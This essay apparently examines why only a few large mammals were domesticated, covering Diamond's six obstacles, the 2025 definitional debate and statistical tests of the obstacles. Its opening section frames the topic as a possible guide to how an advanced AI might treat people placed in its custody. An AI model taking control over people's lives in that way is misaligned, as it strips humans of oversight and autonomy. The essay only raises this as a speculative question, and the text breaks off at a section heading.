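# Usefulness as a condition for domestication, and what it implies for people under an advanced AI

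## What domestication is and which large mammals were domesticated

Domestication is the breeding of a population under human control over generations, so that it comes to differ from its wild ancestors. Dogs, which descend from wolves, were domesticated first, at least 15,000 years ago. Sheep, goats, pigs and cattle followed in Southwest Asia as farming became established. By about 2500 BC, herders in various parts of the world had domesticated nearly all the large animals that people still milk, shear, ride or harness.

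People have tamed many kinds of wild animals, from cranes to bears, but by one well-known count they domesticated only 14 of the 148 large land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet. Part of the reason is the animals' biology, and part may be what an animal gave its keeper in return for its feed.

That second part has drawn attention from outside zoology. Some people expect an advanced AI, meaning an AI system or population of systems more capable than people at nearly every task, and wonder what would happen to people under it. Humans have been the stronger party for thousands of years, and there is a record of which weaker species they kept. If they kept only the ones they could use, an AI might do the same with people. But several standard definitions of domestication already include usefulness, so the record needs to be read with care.

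### Taming, domestication and custody

Hannibal's army crossed the Alps with African elephants, and people in Southeast Asia still use Asian elephants for work, but neither animal is domesticated. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), a history of why some societies came to dominate others, the geographer Jared Diamond describes both as wild elephants that people caught and tamed. Taming means accustoming an individual wild-born animal to people, without changing its population. When a tamed elephant dies, the next handler has to start again with another wild one. Keepers seldom breed elephants, partly because a calf takes so many years to reach a useful size. The Asian elephant is therefore still biologically a wild species after some four thousand years of working for people, which shows that usefulness alone does not get an animal domesticated.

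Writers on the subject have never been comfortable with cases like this, and some call them "semi-domestic", as they do reindeer and camels. A broader term, custody, is more useful here. It means a stronger party's control, for whatever reason, over where a weaker one lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. Work elephants, farm pigs and zoo gorillas are all in custody.

People can control an animal's breeding very strictly without domesticating it. Diamond's example is the California condor. When only a few of the birds survived, the San Diego and Los Angeles zoos identified each one genetically and used a computer program to choose which male should mate with which female. But the zoos wanted to preserve as much of the birds' genetic diversity as they could, which is nearly the opposite of a herder's aim, and nobody expected a product to sell.

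### Usefulness inside the definition

Diamond defines a domesticated animal as one that people have selectively bred in captivity, and so modified from its wild ancestors, "for use by humans" who control its breeding and food supply. He also describes domestication as turning a wild animal into something more useful.

Diamond attributes the change to two processes. People select the individuals that suit them, which is how sheep came to keep their wool and lose their hair and cows came to give so much milk. The animals also adapt to life in a human setting without anyone selecting for it. Several domestic species have smaller brains and duller senses than their ancestors because they no longer have to escape predators. A smaller brain is of no particular use to a herder, so even in Diamond's own examples heritable change is distinct from usefulness.

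Diamond's definition still ties them together. This makes "People domesticate only useful animals" true by definition, so no discovery about any animal could count against it. The zoos' work with condors is an example. Diamond grants that scientists today could control the breeding and feeding of many wild species if they wished, but he finds no economically useful result in that work.

How much the usefulness condition rules out also depends on what counts as a use. Diamond counts the hamster as domesticated, and people keep hamsters as pets. If company is a use, the condition rules out much less than it seems to, and if anything a keeper might want is a use, it rules out nothing.

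### The dispute of 2025

In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2025, Lord, Larson and colleagues propose a definition that leaves out use, control and intention. They define domestication as evolution in response to an anthropogenic niche, an environment that human activity creates. A population is domestic once it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. Their scale runs from "obligate recluses", which thrive only where people leave the land alone, to "obligate synanthropes", which cannot survive without people and are the only populations that count as domestic.

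The paper's definition of domestication leaves out control and use, for several reasons. Between 76 and 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, so a definition based on control fits even the most familiar domestic animal badly. How people use an animal now is also a poor guide to how the relationship began. Farmers now raise nearly all chickens for food, but the wild birds seem to have come to people of their own accord, drawn by the spread of dry rice farming, and more than 500 years passed before anyone regularly ate them. The existing terms were also used inconsistently. The supplement to the paper, *Evolving around humans*, lists 13 coined terms, such as "semi-domestication" and "self-domestication", with 38 different meanings among them.

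The new test classifies some animals in unfamiliar ways. Bed bugs count as domestic because they live only in human structures, and house sparrows and body lice count too. Horses do not, because herds of them survive without people. Pigs do not either, as Brookshire (2025) noted in a *National Geographic* report on the proposal. House cats are domestic in Eurasia, where Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining population away from people, but some cats in the Australian desert are not.

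Patrick Kohl, a biologist at the University of Hohenheim, objected in the same journal that December. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, points out that under the new definition bed bugs are domesticated while racing horses and broiler chickens (fast-growing birds raised for meat) are not. He thinks a definition is flawed if a population can become domestic without evolving. For example, if people cut down an old forest and put up nest boxes, birds that nest in hollow trees come to depend on people, though the birds themselves haven't changed. He also calls it arbitrary to require that a population sustain itself, and asks why a parasite that lives in our clothes should be domestic when one that lives in our hair is not.

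The objection about nest boxes seems to me the strongest of these, and Lord and colleagues had largely conceded it in advance by remarking that honey bees would become domestic if people destroyed their other nesting places. That remark is hard to reconcile with calling domestication an evolutionary process. The broiler example is weaker. Lord and colleagues wrote that broilers cannot be assessed on their own because they breed poorly unless their feed is carefully managed. Their supplement adds that a captive group has the same status as the self-sustaining population it came from, which is why they classify poodles as domestic. By that rule, broilers would presumably have the same status as other chickens.

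Kohl agrees that domestication needs no human intention. His definition goes back to Darwin, and he adapts it from the geneticist Michael Purugganan. A population is undergoing domestication if it provides people with a service or resource and evolves to provide more of it, whether through deliberate breeding or natural selection. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, describes a specialised mutualism in which one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services. The controlling species need not be human, and Purugganan includes insects among the domesticators. His definition is therefore the easiest to apply to a non-human keeper, but it too requires the domesticated species to be useful to its keeper.

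Whether a domesticated animal must be useful depends heavily on the definition. Diamond, Kohl and Purugganan all define domestication in a way that requires usefulness, though Kohl, unlike Diamond, doesn't require that anyone intended the use. Lord and colleagues don't require usefulness, so their definition includes the bed bug, which nobody keeps and people pay to have killed. The bed bug shows that a weaker species can come to depend on a stronger one without benefiting it, but this tells us little about whether the stronger species would ever choose to look after the weaker one.

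In the same month as the PNAS proposal, Spengler and colleagues (2025) published a still wider definition in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. It covers every organism that evolves in response to human activity, even hunting or spraying herbicide. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, observe that on this view people are rapidly driving all life on Earth towards domestication. That may be true, but such a broad definition cannot help explain why people domesticated sheep but not gazelles.

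The definition given at the start, control of breeding plus heritable change, keeps the two parts of Diamond's definition that an observer could check. It leaves out the purpose, human use, so that we can look at cases to settle how domestication is linked to usefulness. Custody is a weaker condition because it requires no change in the animal.

### The fourteen and the 148

According to Diamond, people domesticated 14 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous mammals before the twentieth century. Sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and horses spread across the world, while the other nine mattered only in particular regions.

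| Animal | Wild ancestor and its home | Rough date (BC) | Main early uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | Asiatic mouflon, West and Central Asia | 9000 or earlier | Meat, later milk and wool |
| Goat | Bezoar goat, West Asia | 8000 | Meat, later milk |
| Cattle | Aurochs (extinct), Eurasia and North Africa | 8500 | Meat, later milk and ploughing |
| Pig | Wild boar, Eurasia and North Africa | 9000 | Meat |
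| Horse | Wild horse (extinct), southern Russia | 4000–3500 | Riding and traction |
| Donkey | African wild ass, North Africa | 5000 | Carrying loads |
| Water buffalo | Wild water buffalo, Southeast Asia | 4000 | Meat and ploughing |
| Llama and alpaca | Guanaco, Andes | Between 5000 and 2400 | Meat, loads and wool |
| Bactrian camel | Wild camel (extinct), Central Asia | 2500 | Carrying loads |
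| Arabian camel | Wild camel (extinct), Arabia | 2500 | Carrying loads and riders |
| Reindeer | Wild reindeer, northern Eurasia | Uncertain | Meat, hides and transport |
| Yak | Wild yak, Himalayas and Tibet | Uncertain | Meat, milk and loads |
| Bali cattle | Banteng, Southeast Asia | Uncertain | Meat and ploughing |
| Mithan | Gaur, India and Burma | Uncertain | Meat |

The dates are approximate, and researchers are still revising them. Diamond dated the cases he could to between about 8000 and 2500 BC, with sheep, goats and pigs first and camels last. He had no good evidence for the last four animals in the table. Recent estimates put the first sheep and pigs about a thousand years earlier than he did. The uses are even more approximate. Archaeologists generally think that people first wanted most of these species for their meat, and took on horses, donkeys and camels mainly for work.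 The total is a little uncertain too. Diamond treated the llama and the alpaca as two breeds of one species, but biologists now trace the alpaca to a different wild animal, the vicuña, which might make the count 15.

The ancestors lived in very few places. Diamond compared the number of domesticated species on each continent with the number of candidates, meaning the wild species that people there might have domesticated. He counted North Africa as part of Eurasia.

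| | Eurasia | Sub-Saharan Africa | The Americas | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate species | 72 | 51 | 24 | 1 |
| Domesticated | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share domesticated | 18% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Part of the imbalance comes from how many candidate species each continent had. Eurasia had the most because it is the largest landmass and has the widest range of habitats. The Americas lost most of their big mammals about 13,000 years ago, including native horses and most of the camel family, and in Australia every candidate but the red kangaroo died out around the time people arrived. But the number of candidates doesn't explain all of the imbalance. At Eurasia's rate of domestication, sub-Saharan Africa would have produced about nine domesticated species, and it produced none. Diamond attributes this to the animals rather than the people who lived beside them, and he identifies six obstacles,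 any one of which can keep a species wild.

The figure of 148 depends on his criteria. A candidate had to be a wild land mammal that weighed over 100 pounds (45 kilograms) on average and ate plants or a mixed diet. He left out sea mammals because nobody could easily keep or breed them before modern marine parks. He left out small animals because none of them pulled a plough or carried a rider, and none rivalled the big mammals as food, so he chose the size limit with a farmer's needs in mind. The diet rule also fits those needs, since it takes about ten pounds of feed to grow one pound of animal, and a meat-eater's feed is itself meat.

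This limits what we can conclude from "14 out of 148". Almost every animal on the list, including the 134 that stayed wild, would have been useful to a keeper who could manage it. A rhinoceros, for example, could provide up to three tons of meat. The elephant is counted among the animals that were not domesticated, even though people use it for work. The ratio therefore shows how often people overcame the other difficulties of domesticating a potentially useful large mammal. It cannot show that people passed over useless animals, because Diamond had removed most of the unpromising ones before counting. The list also omits the dog and the cat, the two animals people most often keep for company.

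### Smaller animals

Domesticated animals outside the list are much more varied. People domesticated the chicken, several ducks and geese, the turkey in Mexico and the guinea fowl in Africa for meat, eggs and feathers. They raised rabbits in Europe, guinea pigs in the Andes and a giant rat in West Africa for food, and used ferrets to hunt rabbits. Cats caught mice. Honeybees and silkworm moths are the best-known domesticated insects. Fish were domesticated late, and Chinese breeders were turning a plain carp into the goldfish for its appearance by about the fourth century AD. Some of these species, including the cat, first came to people as scavengers, and nobody set out to use them.

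People also kept domesticating small mammals long after they had stopped domesticating large ones. Rabbits became farm animals only in the Middle Ages, and laboratory rats and pet hamsters date from the twentieth century. There are thousands of small wild species, and Diamond adds that they were "of too little value to traditional societies" to justify the work of raising them. For large mammals, he more or less assumes that the return would have been fair and looks for what prevented their domestication. For small ones, the low return is itself his explanation, although he doesn't measure how much a rabbit was worth to a villager or how much work it took to keep one.

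## Six obstacles to domestication

Diamond argues that six obstacles kept 134 candidates wild: a diet that is hard or expensive to supply, slow growth, reluctance to breed in captivity, a dangerous disposition, a tendency to panic, and a herd structure that people cannot take over.

Diet and slow growth matter mainly because they raise upkeep, which is what a keeper spends on feed, land, labour and controlling the animal. A keeper may still accept high upkeep if the animal gives a good enough return, such as meat, wool, haulage or company. Problems with breeding, temper, panic or herd structure are different because they mostly stop the keeper from controlling the animal in the first place.

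### Diet

Animals use most of their food to stay alive. Diamond estimates that only about 10 percent becomes body weight, so raising a 1,000-pound cow takes about 10,000 pounds of fodder. Raising a 1,000-pound meat-eater takes 10,000 pounds of livestock, or ten cows, which need 100,000 pounds of fodder. A village with enough fodder for a hundred cattle could raise only ten large predators, and would have to slaughter all the cattle to feed them.

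The cow's 10,000 pounds of feed also takes less food from people than the figure suggests. Cattle live on grass, and PBS's *The Story Of... Cattle*, a page that accompanied the television version of Diamond's book, adds that they eat the straw and other leftovers of wheat, barley and rice. People can't eat any of these, but they can eat the meat that a predator would need.

People have still domesticated a few meat-eaters of moderate size. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) lists the dog, the cat, the ferret and the fox. All four are small enough to need little food, and people mostly wanted them for something other than meat. A farm cat largely feeds itself on mice that would otherwise eat the grain. One rabbit feeds a ferret for more than a week, so a hunter whose ferret flushes out several in a day gets far more meat than the ferret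 eats. Dogs can live on scraps and plants, and Diamond points out that the Aztecs and Polynesians, who did fatten dogs to eat, fed them vegetables and garbage. Fur farmers, who began raising foxes in the late nineteenth century, could afford to buy them meat and fish waste because the skins were worth so much.

Eating meat is a serious obstacle to raising an animal for food, but a fairly minor one if the animal is small and kept for another purpose. It has little to do with the 134 failures, because Diamond had already left predators out of his count. Among the remaining plant-eaters and omnivores, diet rules out only picky eaters such as the giant panda, which lives almost entirely on bamboo.

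### Growth rate

Elephants and gorillas eat plants, aren't fussy and carry a great deal of meat, but Diamond argues that they grow too slowly for ranchers to raise. Elephants take up to fifteen years to reach adult size, while cattle mature in two or three.

A rough calculation shows how much more feed a slow-growing animal needs. Suppose an animal eats 2 percent of its body weight a day, about right for cattle, and grows at a steady pace from almost nothing to full size. At full size it would eat 7.3 times its weight in a year, but while growing it averages half that size, so it eats about 3.65 times its final weight each year. A 1,000-pound cow that grows for two and a half years eats about 9,100 pounds, close to Diamond's 10,000. An animal that took fifteen years to reach the same weight would eat about 55,000 pounds. The figure of 10 percent therefore applies only to animals that grow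 about as fast as cattle, and for a fifteen-year animal it is nearer 2 percent.

Raising young also means feeding their mother. A cow can have a calf every year and a wild sow about five piglets, but a gorilla has one infant about every four years and an elephant one calf about every five. The last column below adds the mother's feed between births to that of her young.

| Animal | Years between births | Young per birth | Years to useful size | Feed per pound of grown animal (lb) | With the mother's feed (lb) |
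|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cattle | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 9 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 4 | 1 | 15 | 55 | 84 |
| Elephant | 5 | 1 | 15 | 55 | 91 |

These numbers are crude. Small animals eat more for their weight than large ones, so the pig's figure should be higher and the elephant's lower. But even if an elephant ate half as much for its size as a cow, a pound of elephant would still take about 45 pounds of feed, nearly three times as much as a pound of beef. Counting from mating, it takes a little over three years to produce a grown cow and almost seventeen to produce a grown elephant. The keeper gets nothing back during that time and can lose the whole investment to drought, disease or theft.

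Faster growth isn't necessarily better. Milla, Bastida and colleagues (2018), in *Phylogenetic patterns and phenotypic profiles of the species of plants and mammals*, compared 23 mammals that people farm for food with 885 wild ones. The farmed species were larger as adults, had larger newborns and had lower metabolic rates for their size. These traits suggest a moderate to slow pace of life, with a fairly long youth and few offspring. Body size and metabolism evolve together in mammals, so an animal can hardly be both very large and very quick to grow for its weight, and herders seem to have chosen size over fast growth.

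This contradicts Diamond less than it might seem to. Milla and colleagues compared livestock with wild mammals in general, not with the 148 large candidates, and a cow can live slowly for a mammal and still grow up six times faster than an elephant. But it does suggest that only extreme slowness is an obstacle. Modern cattle also probably grow up faster than the first herders' cattle did. *Disentangling the paradox of inbreeding and telomere dynamics*, a review mainly about the protective caps on chromosomes, reports that domesticated species have undergone changes that may reflect a faster pace of life, including changes in growth and reproduction.

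### The working elephant

Diamond thinks keepers seldom breed working elephants because catching one is much cheaper than raising one. Myanmar's state timber company, which uses elephants to haul logs, has kept a logbook on each animal for decades, so researchers can check his claim.

*Birth seasonality and calf mortality in a large population of Asian elephants* (Mumby, Courtiol and colleagues, 2013) uses the records of 2,350 calves born in the company's camps. Pregnancy lasts about 22 months. Calves stop suckling at around four, and at around five handlers separate them from the herd and tame them. They do light work until they are 17, then full work until they retire at 55. The mother stops working about 11 months into the pregnancy and starts again when the calf is a year old, so the company loses nearly two years of her labour for each calf. Almost a third of the calves (735) died before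 the age of five.

Someone who catches a five-year-old elephant in the forest avoids nearly all the burden of breeding one, because a wild mother has already carried and nursed it and the early deaths have happened in the wild herd. Five was the usual age of capture, according to *Early reproductive investment, senescence and lifetime reproductive success in female Asian elephants*, and about half of Myanmar's timber elephants came from the wild. Capturing elephants was another way to get the same return as breeding them.

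Feed costs explain less here than one might expect, because the company doesn't feed its elephants. They forage unsupervised in the forest at night, so the main drawbacks of raising a calf are lost work and a long wait. This arrangement prevents selective breeding. The females meet both tame and wild bulls there, and nobody chooses which ones. Wild bulls probably sire most of the calves. To choose the fathers, a keeper would have to pen the bulls and pay to feed them.

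Elephants therefore do breed in captivity, at least in this loose form, but nobody selects the parents. This seems true even without the option of capturing wild elephants. Myanmar banned wild capture more than two decades ago and most of its timber elephants are now captive-born, but *Testosterone variation in a semi-captive population of Asian elephants in Myanmar* still describes reproduction that people do not manage. Two decades is only about one elephant generation, so it may be too early to tell whether the ban will change how the company breeds them.

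### Breeding in captivity

People cannot domesticate an animal that won't breed under their control, however useful it is. They have to fetch each one from the wild.

Cheetahs are Diamond's main example of an animal that is hard to breed in captivity. Rulers in Egypt, Assyria and India hunted with them because they are faster than any dog, and one Mughal emperor reportedly kept a thousand, but nearly all were caught in the wild. Several wild brothers may chase a female for days, and this long, rough courtship seems to make her ready to mate. Palaces did not have enough space for this, and zoos had little success breeding cheetahs until the middle of the twentieth century. Giant pandas are also hard to breed, because the female is fertile for only one to three days a year. Zoos now have hundreds of pandas, but they bred them by monitoring hormones and using artificial insemination, which no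 early farmer could have done.

Diamond also used the example of the vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama with extremely fine wool. People in the Andes drove vicuñas into corrals, sheared them and let them go instead of domesticating them. He attributed this to the animal's long courtship, which captivity inhibits, and to the males' hostility to one another. But if the alpaca descends from the vicuña, some herders did get vicuñas to breed in captivity thousands of years ago. A species' behaviour in modern captivity is evidence about whether people could have domesticated it, but this case suggests that it isn't decisive.

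### Dangerous disposition

In theory, bears would make good meat animals. A grizzly can weigh well over half a ton, eats mostly plants, thrives on garbage and grows fairly quickly. The Ainu of northern Japan used to raise wild bear cubs for a ritual, but they killed and ate the cubs at about a year old, before they became dangerous. This was sensible, but it could not lead to domestication because breeding requires adults.

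Diamond gives the same explanation for the rhinoceros, the hippopotamus and the African buffalo. The buffalo is the most striking case, because it grows quickly, weighs up to a ton and lives in herds with a clear ranking, but it is also unpredictable and one of the most dangerous large animals in Africa. Even a gentle rhinoceros would be a poor candidate, since rhinoceroses are mostly solitary and have a calf only every few years.

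Domesticated cattle, horses, pigs and camels also kill people now and then, as Diamond acknowledges, so the obstacle must be a matter of degree. It is also hard to judge from living animals, because a wild buffalo should be compared not with a dairy cow but with the cow's wild ancestor, the aurochs, which stood more than six feet tall at the shoulder. Julius Caesar wrote that the aurochs of the German forests were ferocious and that nobody could tame them, even if they were caught as calves. People in Southwest Asia had domesticated the same species more than eight thousand years earlier, so similar verdicts on other species deserve some caution.

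### Panic

Some prey animals, such as sheep and goats, bunch together when threatened, stand their ground and run only when they have to. Others, such as gazelles and most deer, bolt at the first sign of danger. A herder can drive and pen animals that bunch together, but those that bolt will run into a fence or try to jump it. Diamond describes penned gazelles dying of shock or battering themselves to death.

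Lack of opportunity does not seem to explain why people never domesticated the gazelle. The first settled people of Southwest Asia hunted it more than most other animals, so they knew its habits and had good reason to want a reliable supply. They domesticated sheep and goats in the same region instead. A gazelle can run at about 50 miles an hour and clear some 30 feet in a leap, and people with ropes, brushwood and stone walls could do little to contain it. Some hoofed species are also prone to capture myopathy, an often fatal form of muscle and heart damage that follows being chased, caught or handled.

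Among deer, the reindeer is the exception.

### Herd structure

Diamond thinks that nearly all the large domesticated mammals had ancestors that lived in herds with a stable order of dominance and shared land with neighbouring herds instead of defending separate territories.

Because herd animals stay together, one person can manage many of them. People can also take a position in the herd's order of dominance. In a band of wild horses, every mare knows which others rank above her, and when the band moves, the mares walk in order behind the top mare. A string of domestic horses will follow a person in much the same way. Where herds have overlapping ranges, animals from different herds tolerate one another, so a farmer can put them in one pen. Males that defend territories, as many antelope do in the breeding season, fight when penned together. Diamond's example of an animal that lacks only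 the right social order is the North American bighorn sheep, which looks like an obvious candidate for domestication because its Asian relative, the mouflon, became the domestic sheep.

Cats and ferrets are solitary, but nobody needed to herd them. The donkey is harder to explain. Steklis and colleagues collected field studies of the horse family and found that the donkey's wild ancestor, the African wild ass, has almost none of the required habits. Its groups form and break up, there is little ranking among the females, and males defend areas with food or water. Plains zebras have much the same herd structure as horses, yet people did not domesticate them. Perhaps a household needed only a donkey or two to carry loads and could tie each one up, so herding hardly mattered. Herd structure looks more like a help in raising large numbers of animals than a condition every species had to meet.

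### Which obstacles a better return can overcome

People can overcome obstacles that raise upkeep when the return is high enough. Fox farmers covered the cost of feed by selling fur, and if elephant meat had been valuable enough, someone might have waited fifteen years for an elephant to grow. A higher return does less to overcome obstacles to control. However much people wanted gazelle milk, a gazelle that killed itself against a fence would provide only a carcass, which a hunter could have got with less trouble.

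The distinction isn't sharp, because control also takes resources. Zoos now breed cheetahs, keep rhinoceroses behind steel barriers and sedate nervous deer before moving them. For the most part, then, such animals weren't impossible to control, but controlling them would have taken more resources than an early herder was likely to get back. This bears on whether usefulness decides which animals people keep. Diamond doesn't list uselessness among his six obstacles, though the Victorian scientist Francis Galton included usefulness in his own earlier list. But a keeper can judge a diet too demanding or growth too slow only by comparing the resources an animal needs with what it will give back, so usefulness enters Diamond's account through diet and growth.

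### The Anna Karenina principle

Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina* opens with the remark that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Diamond applies this to animals and calls it the Anna Karenina principle. Domesticated species resemble one another because each had to get past all six obstacles, but any one obstacle can keep a species wild. Most species can therefore fail even if no single fault is common.

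If a species has a 0.7 chance of getting past each obstacle, and the six chances are independent, its chance of getting past all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Out of 148 species, about 17 would succeed, which is close to the actual 14. (A chance of 0.675 would give almost exactly 14.) About 30 percent, or 45 species, would fail at exactly one obstacle. Near misses would far outnumber successes, which is why it is so easy to find wild animals that look as if people should have domesticated them.

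The closeness of 17 to 14 is not evidence for the theory, because the 0.7 pass rate is only an illustration and nobody has measured how many species pass each test. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, because some of the traits probably have common causes. Steklis and colleagues suggest that hoofed animals living among many large predators evolved to be more aggressive and quicker to flee, which would link bad temper to a tendency to panic. Milla and colleagues suggest that a slower pace of life may be genetically linked to boldness, tameness or sociability, though they did not test this. Panic may also prevent breeding, since an animal that is terrified in a pen is unlikely to mate there.

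If traits go together like this, more species should pass. Suppose the six obstacles came in three pairs, so that a species passed or failed both members of a pair together. With the same chance of 0.7 for each pair, about 34 percent of species would pass, or roughly 51 of the 148. To get back to 14, the chance of passing each pair would have to be about 46 percent. A trait that helps with one obstacle can also hurt with another. Among plant-eaters, animals of open country tend to live in large herds, which helps a keeper, but they often rely on running away, which doesn't. With links of that kind, fewer species would pass all six obstacles than independence predicts. The ratio of 14 to 148 is therefore compatible with six weak obstacles, three strong ones, or other combinations, and we can't tell from it which obstacles excluded the most species.

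The species aren't independent of one another either, since relatives inherit similar traits. Of Diamond's fourteen, seven belong to the cattle family (sheep, goats, cattle, water buffalo, yaks, Bali cattle and mithan), three to the camel family and two to the horse family. Milla and colleagues found the same clustering in their longer list of farmed mammals, where about 40 percent of the species came from the cattle family and all of them came from ten families. People may have domesticated several species from each of a few promising families, in which case there are far fewer than 148 separate trials to learn from.

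## Testing the obstacles against the record

Diamond's obstacles explain the low number of domesticated species only if the animals themselves were hard to domesticate. The cause could instead have been the people living near them, who may have had no experience of keeping animals or no reason to start. Diamond argued against that possibility in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and again in a 2002 review in *Nature*, where he gave six lines of evidence.

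### Why Diamond blames the animals

People outside Eurasia took up Eurasian livestock quickly once they could get it. Native peoples of the North American plains were hunting on horseback within a few generations of getting Spanish horses, and herders in southern Africa kept sheep and cattle long before Europeans arrived. These peoples had no objection to keeping animals. But that doesn't show they would have domesticated a suitable local species, because an imported herd removes much of the reason to start one. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) describes how people in Libya penned and herded Barbary sheep, a wild relative of sheep and goats. They were able to keep these animals, but gave them up after a better substitute, domestic sheep and goats, arrived from Asia about 8,000 years ago.

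The early dates of domestication are weak evidence for the same reason. Herders added almost no large species after 2500 BC, which Diamond takes to mean that they had run out of suitable ones. They may instead have stopped because cattle, sheep and horses already gave them what they wanted.

Diamond's point about knowledge is stronger. Hunters and gatherers knew the value of thousands of wild species and harvested them for millennia without domesticating them. According to Larson and Fuller, gazelle hunters in the Near East even managed the herds by sparing breeding females, but the gazelle stayed wild.

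Diamond also argues that people domesticated several species more than once, in places far apart, which suggests that they would domesticate a suitable animal wherever they met it. Modern cattle, sheep, goats, horses and pigs carry very different lineages of mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, and many researchers once took each lineage as the trace of a separate domestication. Larson and Fuller show how a single domestication could leave the same pattern. When herders moved into a new region, their animals bred with the wild ones there and picked up local lineages. Archaeological evidence suggests that people domesticated most species only once, with exceptions such as pigs, which they domesticated separately in Anatolia and East Asia.

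This correction somewhat weakens the wider argument. Aurochs and wild boar both ranged from Europe to East Asia. If people domesticated each in only one or two places, then most people who lived beside these suitable animals never domesticated them. The absence of domesticated species in sub-Saharan Africa would then be weaker evidence that the animals there were unsuitable. Farming plants seems to have come more easily. People may have started growing crops independently in as many as 20 regions, whereas Larson and Fuller count perhaps three where early animal domestication began.

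Diamond's other two lines of evidence are that modern breeders have added little to the list and that he could identify specific obstacles in particular species.

### The charge of circularity

One objection to the argument from specific obstacles is that it is circular. If the only reason to call the zebra unsuitable is that nobody domesticated it, then "people domesticated the suitable species" explains nothing. Diamond replies that anyone can assess the obstacles without knowing which species were domesticated. For example, a zoologist can find out how long an elephant takes to grow, how often a gorilla gives birth and whether male antelope fight when penned together.

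The reply works well for growth, diet and breeding rate, which we can measure in any species. It works less well for temper and panic, because much of what we know about them comes from people who tried to handle the animals and gave up. The wild ancestors of cattle, horses and both domestic camels are extinct, so nobody can try to handle an aurochs or a Bronze Age wild horse and compare it with a zebra.

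Diamond also sets no threshold for any obstacle, such as how dangerous is too dangerous, or how loose a herd can be before a person can no longer lead it. With six obstacles and no thresholds, it is easy to find a fault in any species that stayed wild and overlook the same fault in one that was domesticated. The donkey's ancestor had the wrong social structure and the aurochs had a reputation for being dangerous, yet both were domesticated. In a fair test, researchers would score all 148 candidates on every obstacle before checking which ones were domesticated. Nobody has done that, but Steklis and colleagues tried something like it on a smaller scale.

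### Sixty-five hoofed mammals

Steklis and colleagues chose hoofed mammals because most large domesticated animals are hoofed and because good data exist for them. For 65 species, they recorded adult body mass, breadth of diet, gregariousness (the tendency to live in groups) and whether the species suffers from capture myopathy, which they used as a stand-in for how badly an animal reacts to people.

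They then gave each species a score for domestication. Wild species scored 0. For domesticated species, they based the score on the route to human control, following a scheme by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. On the commensal route, animals such as dogs and cats came to settlements for scraps or mice and gradually grew used to people. On the prey route, hunters running short of game began to manage wild herds of animals such as sheep, goats and cattle, and ended up breeding them. Species that took either route scored 1. On the directed route, people who already kept livestock set out to domesticate a particular animal for a particular purpose. Horses, donkeys and camels took this route and scored 2, because they passed through fewer stages before people controlled their breeding.

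Steklis and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the score while holding the others constant. Because related species aren't independent evidence, they used a version that accounts for the species' family tree.

| Trait | Predicted effect on score | Estimated effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass (logarithm) | Higher | +0.060 | 0.132 | 0.65 |
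| Breadth of diet | Higher | −0.224 | 0.118 | 0.064 |
| Gregariousness | Higher | +0.304 | 0.166 | 0.073 |
| Capture myopathy | Lower | −0.278 | 0.134 | 0.042 |

Only capture myopathy was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Hoofed species that suffer from it scored about 0.28 points lower on the scale from 0 to 2. The four traits together explained only 21.14 percent of the variation in scores.

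Steklis and colleagues conclude that several traits long thought to matter made no significant contribution, but their results call for a more cautious reading. The 95 percent confidence interval for capture myopathy runs from about −0.55 to −0.01, just excluding zero, while the interval for gregariousness runs from about −0.03 to +0.64, just including it. The data therefore can't really show that one of these traits matters more than the other. Even if none of the four traits had any effect, four independent tests would have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

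The study also tests only half of Diamond's obstacles. Breadth of diet, gregariousness and capture myopathy correspond roughly to his obstacles of diet, herd structure and panic, but the model leaves out growth rate, breeding in captivity and temper. The result gives some support to panic as an obstacle.

### Ease of domestication or human interest

The scale is a bigger problem than the statistics. Steklis and colleagues intended it to measure how easily people could domesticate a species, but it ranks the camel as easier than the goat, which herders domesticated more than 5,000 years earlier. A score of 2 shows that people already had livestock, knew how to manage it and wanted something specific from a new animal, usually transport. The score may reflect human interest as much as the animal itself.

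Steklis and colleagues checked the scale against the time since each domesticated species first had significant dealings with people. Species with higher scores had a shorter history with people (a correlation of −0.58), which the team took as a sign that the scale works. But the directed route was open only to people who already had domestic animals, so species on that route had to come later. The correlation would appear even if directed species were no easier to domesticate than others.

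The same difficulty affects their reconstruction of the past. They used the family tree to estimate the scores of extinct ancestors and concluded that the camel family's inclination towards domestication goes back some 34 to 40 million years. Traits that make an animal manageable could be that old. But the score describes what people did with camels and llamas in the last few thousand years, and animals don't inherit people's decisions.

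Darwin thought an animal's other traits were secondary to its usefulness. Steklis and colleagues mention usefulness in their review of earlier theories, but they tested only traits for which they had numerical data, and usefulness was not one of them. Testing it would require estimating what each wild species could have offered a keeper at the time, given the available substitutes. Without that estimate, the study can't show whether people passed over a species because it was hard to keep or because they had little use for it. Usefulness may also already affect the result, since the top score goes to species that people chose for a purpose.

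Body mass did matter in the comparison by Milla and colleagues, probably because they looked at all kinds of mammals, while nearly all hoofed species are already large. They also considered whether farming had produced the size and slow metabolism of livestock. Many livestock species shrank after domestication, so the first herders must have started with lineages that were already large and slow-living.

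It is less clear why they did. A large animal with a low metabolic rate eats less for its weight, which lowers upkeep, and it also carries more meat, which raises the return. Milla and colleagues left out animals that people domesticated for purposes other than food. They counted as farmed several species that Diamond treats as failures, including the moose, the musk ox, the American bison and the eland, a large African antelope, because farmers in some regions raise them regularly. Whether each case is an early stage of domestication or a dead end depends on its history, which neither statistical study examines.

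### Capture myopathy and the zebra

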